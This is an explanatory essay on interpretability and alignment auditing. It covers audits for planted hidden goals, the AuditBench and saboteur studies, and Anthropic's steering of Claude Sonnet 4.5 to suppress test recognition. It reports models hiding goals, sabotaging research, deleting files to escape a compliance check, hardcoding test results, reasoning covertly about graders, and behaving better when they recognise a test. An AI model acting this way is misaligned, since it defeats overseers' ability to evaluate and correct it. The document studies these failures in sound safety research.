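4. How far does the conclusion reach beyond the tested conditions? There may be nothing beyond them. The modular-addition network accepts only 12,769 sums, and Nanda and colleagues checked them all.
5. How do people find errors and correct them? Other researchers can download the same network and repeat the analysis, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did.

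The answer to the fourth question limits what these successes show about trust. The physics standard is valuable because it supports predictions about untested conditions, but these networks have so few inputs that we can't test their explanations this way.

### Should researchers aim for complete understanding?

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has long argued for understanding neural networks by starting with their small parts. Researchers can describe a small part precisely enough for an experiment to prove them wrong, and they can then base larger claims on the descriptions that are confirmed. If they could list everything a model represents, they could also check that the list contained nothing dangerous.

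In December 2025, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended what he called an ambitious programme with the same aim. He argued that knowing a model's mechanisms can distinguish between explanations that behaviour alone cannot, for instance when a model might be scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to comply). He also thought researchers could measure their progress by whether their explanations became simpler and more faithful. Gao and his colleagues had trained small language models in which most weights were zero, so each part connected to few others and was easier to trace. Such models need far more computing than ordinary ones of the same ability.

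Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for complete mechanisms was misguided. They wrote that years of work had produced little of practical use, and that a model terabytes in size may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to study broad patterns in a model's activations, much as meteorologists study weather without tracking every molecule.

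Researchers could replace more than 200,000 weights in a network trained on modular addition with a few formulas because modular addition follows a simple rule. No simple rule generates the capitals of the world's countries or the exceptions in English spelling, so a model that can reproduce them must store them. But an engineer doesn't need to list every stored fact to find out whether a model lies. It could be enough to understand how the model uses those facts when it answers, though nobody knows how long that explanation would be.

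Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has changed his mind about ambitious reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had turned from that goal to problems that matter directly for AI safety. It thinks near-complete explanations are far out of reach, though it cannot rule out achieving the earlier goal with enough time. As an example of useful partial knowledge, it cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers altered the model's activations to make it less likely to recognize that it was being tested.

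The DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders influenced this decision. These tools describe a network's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, mainly by making the descriptions match the original activations more closely. In hindsight, the team did not know how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more from practical tasks, on which the tools often performed disappointingly, and it now chooses tasks where success would be real evidence of progress towards safety.

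Critics replied that scientists rarely know in advance what a discovery will be good for. Newton, for example, could not have planned his work on mechanics around its later uses. A team that takes on only problems with measurable near-term results may never find the theory that would make guarantees possible. The worry is reasonable for the field as a whole but less so for a single company's team, since others can continue the ambitious work.

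Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are even less optimistic than the DeepMind team about what researchers know. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that present understanding falls far short of what people would need to control an AI more intelligent than themselves. Even if researchers could see a model planning something harmful, that alone wouldn't show them how to build one that didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build an AI more intelligent than people. The pragmatists, who also think complete understanding is far away, conclude instead that researchers should get what they can from partial knowledge.

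### Can people read single neurons?

For years, one argument that networks could not be completely understood was that individual neurons made no sense. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate those concepts before they can study the network, and sparse autoencoders were meant to do this.

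In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described with as few ordinary neurons as features from these tools. In October, Cammarata studied the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron as two halves, one for positive activations and one for negative. He estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

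Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix concepts are extending one concept to related cases. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak responses one counts and what one considers a single job.

In November, his colleagues presented technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which calls neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable. For each word fragment, they silenced all but the most active 8% or so of neurons in the parts of one model they tested, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

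*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai, repeated this measurement on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons overall that it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Larger models may therefore be proportionally cleaner but still give people more to explain.

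*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to both a password-cracking program and one of the four Gospels. The connection is clear from its output, since it contributes the name John to both answers. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

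Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests neurons as safety tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it.

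These findings weaken the claim that large networks are hopelessly tangled, but they do not explain any large network. Researchers disagreed about how the modular-addition network added even though most of its neurons had a single clear frequency. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous testingthewaters recalls that the field's founders hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron description that is accurate on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

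### Anthropic turns to present-day safety

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities too. It used to focus mainly on fully understanding how neural networks work, but over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported a similar loss of visibility from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor activations for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

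Another reason is that models have already misbehaved outside the laboratory, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need an explanation of such behavior while the model is still in use. The team still does basic research on how models think and how training shapes them, but a complete explanation is no longer its main goal.

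## Audits that search for a deliberately planted goal

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or tendencies its developer did not intend. If auditors find nothing in a real model, they cannot tell whether they missed something. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on models with a known problem. One group trains the problem into a model, and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

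### A model that tried to please its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it had apparently learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, they trained it to conceal this goal.

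Four teams investigated the model. The three that could examine its weights and search its training data all found the goal, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing answers. Because they had access to both the data and the model's internals, their success does not show how much access to the internals helped.

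Later work suggests that the internal tools mostly helped people search the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the tools helped the auditor trace the model's odd behaviour back to its training. For example, an auditor might see which feature was active when the model added chocolate to a recipe, then look for training documents that activated the same feature. The blogger Dubach writes that anyone with the data can find the problem in seconds with a keyword search. The searcher must first think of the right keyword, though, and a sparse autoencoder could suggest one. Even so, the tool helps a developer, who has the data, less than the teams' success might suggest.

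A natural language autoencoder, a newer tool, describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. An auditor using one without the training data found the goal in 12–15% of attempts, which Dubach puts at four to five times the rate with other methods. The model's internals evidently contain useful information about the goal, but the auditor still missed it in most attempts.

### Automated auditors

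A human team can attempt such a test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the goal planted by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on an early guess, so the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and data search were both very important to finding the goal. However, Anthropic had used this test while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

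A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had already named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read many suspicious conversations to confirm them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger collection of 56 models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, two trained on example conversations and two on documents that described it. One model in each pair then received weaker training in keeping the behaviour secret, and the other received stronger training.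 Before this secrecy training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts. The stronger secrecy training reduced this to about 2%.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of an audit, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
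|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what a user would write, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of the first three methods, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
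| Steering towards honesty (adding a direction to the model's activations) | 22.3% |

The three best methods were all behavioural. On models with weaker secrecy training, the five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned from documents, but made almost no difference when they had learned from conversations. On models with stronger secrecy training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Across all 56 models, these gains and losses roughly cancel out. The average includes honesty steering, which lowered the success rate everywhere, so some of the other internal tools did better than the average.

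Internal tools could still provide a useful clue. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active features about AI governance, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. Two of the behavioural methods with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no internal tool exposed it. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed up this clue.

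The agent often had the evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such evidence. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, so the results may understate how much the tools could help a more capable agent.

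### Telling bad models from good ones

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the agent never had to decide whether there was one, and it would not have been penalized for always reporting a problem. Auditors of a real model have to make that decision, and a false alarm could delay a harmless product.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two harmless versions without this training in the test. An automated agent generated about 2,100 conversations with the models. Bowman then read its reports and a selection of the conversations, and correctly classified all five models within two hours.

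The agent's overall reports and scores identified only one of the saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but its summaries omitted it, and the average scores didn't reveal it because even the harmless models often behaved strangely. A developer who read only the summaries would have missed two models that sometimes wrote that they intended sabotage.

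Catching three saboteurs out of three is encouraging, but the true detection rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, because a method with that rate would catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The researchers had not trained these saboteurs to hide, so the rate for secretive ones could be even lower.

### Why planted goals may be easier to find

A detection rate applies to the kind of problem the auditors practised on. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by further training a finished model on a small amount of data about one subject. This can leave the subject active inside the model even in unrelated conversations. An auditor can then find it by looking for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might not stand out this way.

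In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects its detection. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how easily tools could detect the quirk varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, which is more realistic, and generally much harder to detect when the model had picked them up by imitating another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave little usable signal.

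Artificial tests can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour sometimes damages the model's general abilities. They applied the logit lens, a simple tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, to 19 models with the quirks used by Szablewski and colleagues. The tool revealed quirks more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect damage to the test model.

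The most direct evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of surprising answers from ordinary models and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program that picks a random number because the names of the program's two inputs misled it. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

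They then showed another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) had all helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none improved these predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that the first caused the second. The output of natural language autoencoders stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

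Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because the causes were already in the prompt, so the activations contained nothing unusual. But predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a goal, and a lasting hidden goal might leave more unusual traces than a misread program. The researchers also did not let the tools change activations, since that would have been close to running the experiment. The result still weakens the case for assuming that success with planted goals will carry over.

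### Finding deception and ruling it out

Many researchers have hoped that interpretability would eventually provide a reliable way to detect a deceptive AI. Such an AI could tell people whatever they wanted to hear, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that looking inside models might also let developers systematically block every jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards).

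Neel Nanda once hoped that interpretability could reliably detect deceptive AI, but he argued against this view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* in May 2025. He thought its supporters were right about the flaws of behavioural tests but overlooked equally serious flaws in interpretability.

Finding deception is much easier than ruling it out. Researchers need only one example to show that a model deceives people. They could find a mechanism, switch it off and check that the deception stops, even if they understood nothing else about the model. But to show that the model never deceives anyone, they would have to account for every mechanism that could produce deception, including kinds they had not thought of. Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough.

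Explaining 99% of a model's computation may leave more than a 1% chance of missing a deceptive mechanism, because researchers naturally explain the easiest parts first, and a complicated or rarely used mechanism is more likely to be in the remainder. The chance would be 1% if the mechanism were equally likely to be anywhere in the model. Several parts might also look harmless separately and produce deception only together.

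Interpretability tools inevitably leave part of a model unexplained. A sparse autoencoder only approximately reproduces a model's activations, and its features may not exactly match their labels. Nanda thinks models have some clean structure along with a vast number of special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that deception is part of the clean structure, but he is not sure.

Researchers also cannot look up what a large model is really computing. They can compare two explanations of its computation, but they may not notice when a convincing one is wrong. Planted goals solve part of this problem because researchers know what they trained the model to do, though they still do not know how the model does it. A very capable AI might also learn to make its computation hard to read.

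Nanda concluded that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide highly reliable safety for an AI far more intelligent than people. He tentatively defined high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He wants developers to combine several imperfect methods. Interpretability could help them monitor models with little computation, investigate strange incidents, and make behavioural tests more realistic by hiding from the model that it is being tested. Anthropic later tried hiding this in its release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

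Combining internal tools with behavioural tests helps most when their failures are independent. An internal tool adds nothing if it misses every model that the behavioural tests miss. In AuditBench, stronger secrecy training made models harder to audit with both kinds of tool, so developers should not assume that they fail independently.

### Replies to Nanda

One objection, similar to Gao's argument for ambitious interpretability, is that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that acts the same in every test. This is a good reason to keep developing tools that examine a model's internals, but it does not make the existing ones reliable.

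A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new model from that part and run it instead, leaving out any deceptive mechanism in the remaining 0.1%. Nanda replied that an explanation built with today's tools could include the unwanted behaviour without anyone noticing, for example in the exact values of the activations. He was more worried that nobody knows how to understand 99.9% of a model. Another commenter estimated that the best explanations account for 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that they try to explain.

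Others expect a model's internals to become more informative than its answers. Companies train their products heavily to sound friendly and honest, while researchers give their test models much less of this training. Behavioural methods may therefore work better in AuditBench than they would on a real product. The benchmark's results offer some support for this, since no tool helped much on models that were trained on conversations and then given the stronger secrecy training. But on those models, the internal tools did no better than the behavioural ones.

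A more optimistic reply is that developers only need to know whether deception is common and increasing from one model to the next, or rare and decreasing. That would be much easier than making a complete list of a model's mechanisms. A tool that missed many cases might still reveal the trend, but only if it missed a similar share in each new model. If models became better at hiding deception, auditors could see less of it even as it increased.

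### The five questions

1. What do people know about the system? Auditors know how the model behaved in the conversations they tried, which may number in the thousands. They can also identify some of the concepts active inside it, and the developer can search its training data.
2. What remains unknown? Much of the computation has no explanation, and auditors may not have thought of the kind of goal the model has.
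3. What evidence fills the gap? The main evidence is how often the same methods find planted problems. Tests on harmless models, which are rarer, help show how often the methods raise false alarms.
4. How far does the conclusion reach beyond the tested conditions? Detection rates vary a great deal even within one benchmark. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 hidden behaviours.
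5. How do people find errors and correct them? In a planted test, the researchers reveal the answer and the auditors learn what they missed. After a real audit, a missed goal may come to light only when the model acts on it. Developers can keep old models and audit them again as tools improve, but by then customers may have been using them for months.

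## The release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025 Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before releasing it, using some of the same tools as the experiments in which researchers plant a goal in a model. In those experiments the researchers know what the auditors should find, but nobody knew what this audit would find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document that accompanied the release, describes what the company believes was the first such audit of a leading language model's internals.

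Anthropic gave the model 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 did about 11% of the time. This result seemed too good, and in more than 80% of its answers Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

### A model that recognised its tests

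Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic points out that people who crash-test cars do not have to account for this.

Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it might be in a test. When a simulated user kept reversing his political opinions, the model replied that people do not change their minds that way and that he was probably testing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Sonnet 4.5 raised this possibility unprompted in 16.6% of its outputs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute directly asked the models to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors, so it may have been more inclined to think about tests without being better at spotting them.

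Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found that Sonnet 4.5 deceived people less often than other models did. Apollo could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested was part of the reason.

Anthropic first tried to make the tests more realistic. In its automated audits, one AI model plays out scenarios with another, and Anthropic added a third model to reject implausible messages. This reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what the developer intended) by about 5%.

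Researchers could also throw out every answer that mentions a test and count misbehaviour in the rest, but this works only if the model always mentions a test when it recognises one. Anthropic's researchers had to look at the model's activations to find out whether it sometimes recognised tests without saying so.

### What changed inside the model

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a middle layer. They used it to compare the finished model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For each set of prompts, they ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.

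The feature that rose most on the honeypots was one the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content". Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also rose sharply on various tests for misalignment. The researchers measured the honeypot activations only while the model read the prompt, so the rise could not reflect its later remarks about being in a test. The features barely changed on ordinary documents.

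Some features became less active on the honeypots, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters. Anthropic took this as a hint that training had also made the model genuinely better behaved.

A second method exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. A language model gives every possible next word fragment a score, and higher-scoring fragments are more likely to come next. If the older model's score is s₀ and the newer one's is s₁, the researchers used

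s₁ + α(s₁ − s₀)

With α = 0 this is the newer model, and with α = 1 every change from the older model is twice as large. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier. In at least one scenario it did so when the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 did not, which suggests that the ordinary model may also have had some unspoken recognition of the test.

### Finding a direction and subtracting it

Neither comparison shows that recognising a test changes what the model does. To find out whether it does, the researchers tried to suppress the recognition by subtracting directions from the model's activations, a form of steering.

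They found some of the directions by comparing prompts. They gave the model the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", then recorded the activations at the end of each. Calling these lists of numbers a(fictional) and a(real), the direction is

v = a(fictional) − a(real)

Most of what the two sentences share cancels out, so v should mainly represent the difference between fiction and reality. To make a scenario seem more real, the researchers subtracted cv, where c sets the strength, from the activations at every position in the text.

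Suppose a layer had only two activations, (6, 2) for the fictional sentence and (2, 2) for the real one. Then v is (4, 0). If a honeypot produces (5, 7), subtracting half of v gives (3, 7). This moves the first number towards its value for the real sentence and leaves the second unchanged.

A sparse autoencoder provides directions more readily, because each of its features already corresponds to one. The researchers tried 14 directions in all:

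- four were the features that had risen during training;
- six were other features, such as one for living in a simulation or dream;
- four came from pairs of prompts, two contrasting fictional or hypothetical situations with real ones and two about being in a test.

Steering has no effect if it is too weak and makes the model write nonsense if it is too strong. The researchers gave all the autoencoder directions the same length, a fixed multiple of the average size of the activations at that layer. They multiplied the directions from prompt pairs by a common number, so their lengths still differed. They chose both settings by trial and error and used weaker steering in long conversations. The system card does not give the values, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers need a more systematic way to choose them.

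### What happened under steering

Steering in any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often in the honeypots. The effect of steering on misbehaviour varied with the direction and the type of test.

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
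| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model worked for a company and had been sharing its techniques with students. A compliance check was about to expose this, but the model could delete the files without leaving a record. Normally it refused and said it would be open about what it had done. When the researchers subtracted a direction representing being in a test, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The model may therefore have normally refused partly because it recognized the test, although its answer did not mention one.

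Google DeepMind's interpretability team later described the experiment as revealing misalignment at a rate of about 8%. That is close to the highest result from any of the 14 directions, most of which produced 1–5% or none. Picking the highest of several noisy results tends to exaggerate an effect. But steering probably suppressed only some of the model's recognition, so removing all of it could have a larger effect.

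The DeepMind team also wrote that the model chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic found no evidence of a wish to fool the testers. It suggested that recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. That explanation is less worrying, but the test scores would be misleading either way.

Anthropic emphasised that even the worst steered result was no higher than Sonnet 4's 11%. But 9 misaligned answers to 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%, so the honeypot results cannot show that the steered model was better than Sonnet 4. The research-sabotage test is stronger evidence of improvement, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of those scenarios and the steered Sonnet 4.5 in only a few per cent.

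### Did steering cause the misbehaviour?

Changing a model's activations might make it misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the others. This reduced talk of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions in the honeypots, so it is unlikely that just any change of that size would have produced the result. The control is a weaker check on the directions from prompt pairs, including the one in the file-deletion example, because those had different lengths.

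A direction may also represent more than its label suggests. The "fake or suspicious content" feature makes the model more likely to write "fake", but also "fraud", so subtracting it could make the model less alert both to a possible test and to wrongdoing within the scenario. Anthropic could not rule out such a mixture but thought it unlikely, partly because the paired prompts contain nothing about good or bad behaviour.

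In one long conversation with that feature suppressed, the model used private data marked "do not use" and wrote that it was violating the company's policy by doing so. At least in that case, it could still identify the action as wrong. The steered model that deleted the files wrote no reasoning about the deletion, whereas Claude models that misbehave without steering usually write some. Anthropic considered whether steering might have slightly damaged the model's ability to reason.

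The researchers also looked for the effect in an unsteered model. They collected 1,000 honeypot answers from an earlier snapshot, because the finished model mentioned tests too often for the comparison. Among answers that did not mention a test, four of the autoencoder features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. Recognising a test therefore seems to have influenced the model's choices, but it explains only a small part of why the model behaved well in some answers and badly in others.

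### What the audit could not rule out

The experiment showed that the honeypots had made Sonnet 4.5 look better than it was, but it could not rule out other problems with the model.

Comparing snapshots can reveal only features that the autoencoder had captured and that changed between snapshots. A harmful tendency that was equally strong in the first and last snapshots would not have stood out. The researchers found no features for deception or secrecy that grew, but described these experiments as "far from airtight".

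Steering can also uncover only misbehaviour that the scenario makes possible. The honeypots were very similar to scenarios from the model's training, so its good behaviour might not carry over to unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's alignment tests left out non-English conversations and requests with images. The company concluded that even a perfect understanding of how the model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and that it also needed to observe the model in fully realistic, high-stakes situations.

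### The decision to release

Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely "one of the most trustworthy systems yet released" and released it under AI Safety Level 3, a set of security measures and safeguards against misuse.

The internal evidence played little visible part in that decision. In the section of the system card that explains it, Anthropic compares the model with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make weapons, and does not mention the model's internals. Sonnet 4.5 was not different enough from earlier models to require a full assessment under the company's policy, and it was well below the thresholds for stricter protections.

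The audit had more influence on how Anthropic interpreted its alignment tests. It made the perfect honeypot score less convincing but also supported the claim that the model had improved for reasons other than recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news report, likewise concluded that the results did not suggest a secretly misaligned model.

This evidence has some value because the tests could have produced a worse result. When the researchers steered an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, it sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. The same result in the finished model would have undermined the claim that it was safer. But Anthropic used its own earlier models as the benchmark. Such comparisons can prevent a decline in safety from one model to the next, but they show that a model is safe enough only if the previous one was.

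### The five questions

1. What do people know about the system? They know how the model behaved in thousands of test conversations. They also know that certain directions in its activations affect both how often it mentions tests and, in some scenarios, whether it misbehaves.
2. What remains unknown? Anthropic does not know the mechanism by which recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, and most of the model's computation has no explanation.
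3. What evidence fills the gap? Anthropic's staff used early versions for ordinary programming, and a monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions there. It occasionally found insecure settings or changes nobody had asked for, but no attempt to hide them.
4. How far does the conclusion reach beyond the tested conditions? The effect of steering varied so much among three kinds of test that nobody could confidently predict it for a fourth.
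5. How do people find errors and correct them? Researchers can repeat the steering experiment after making the tests more realistic. If steering then makes less difference, the new tests probably depend less on whether the model recognises them.

### The 2026 system cards

Anthropic recommended making audits of model internals a standard part of pre-release safety testing, and it has continued to do them. Evaluation awareness has since appeared in other kinds of test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reported that the model had recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers.

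Anthropic again used a sparse autoencoder for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods, the autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradient attribution, which estimates how much an output would change if a feature were slightly stronger or weaker, to find the features that mattered most. Yalvaçer writes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that they also looked for signs that the model was aware of being evaluated but didn't say so, and tested whether suppressing this awareness changed its behaviour.

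In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic concluded from the model's internals that it was aware at the time that these actions were wrong. This suggests that the model had not simply misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

The company also found that the model sometimes reasoned about how it would be graded without mentioning it in its output. Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, reports that this happened in about 24% of training episodes on programming tasks where cheating the grader was a particular risk. This apparently affected mainly how the model presented its work, not the code itself.

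Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far. The company's August risk report listed the possibility of more widespread evaluation awareness among its limitations.

The latest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November together with Fable 5.2, a version with stricter safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each conversation from the automated audits, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the share of conversations that scored this high:

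| Model | Conversations in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A model that suspects a test might, for example, only word its answer more carefully, so these figures do not mean that Mythos 5.2 would have misbehaved in 43% of conversations if it had thought they were real. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how, or how much, awareness changes the model's behaviour. If that is right, readers learn less about this from the new system card than from the Sonnet 4.5 card a year earlier.

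A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes adding a line to a programming task stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the model's behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

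Recognising a test can make a model behave worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes Google DeepMind research in which Gemini behaved less ethically when it took an artificial scenario for a puzzle. In one case, it reasoned that the solution must be blackmail. Developers therefore cannot correct a test score by assuming that awareness always makes a model look safer.

### Whether internal findings changed a release

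There is no public sign that an internal finding delayed or blocked any of these releases. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, but Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* attributes this to a US export-control directive. Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations because the model has weaker safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

With the release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It did so because of models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, which people could observe without looking at any activations. Anthropic still released both models, and it kept the estimate at "low" for Opus 5.5 in September.

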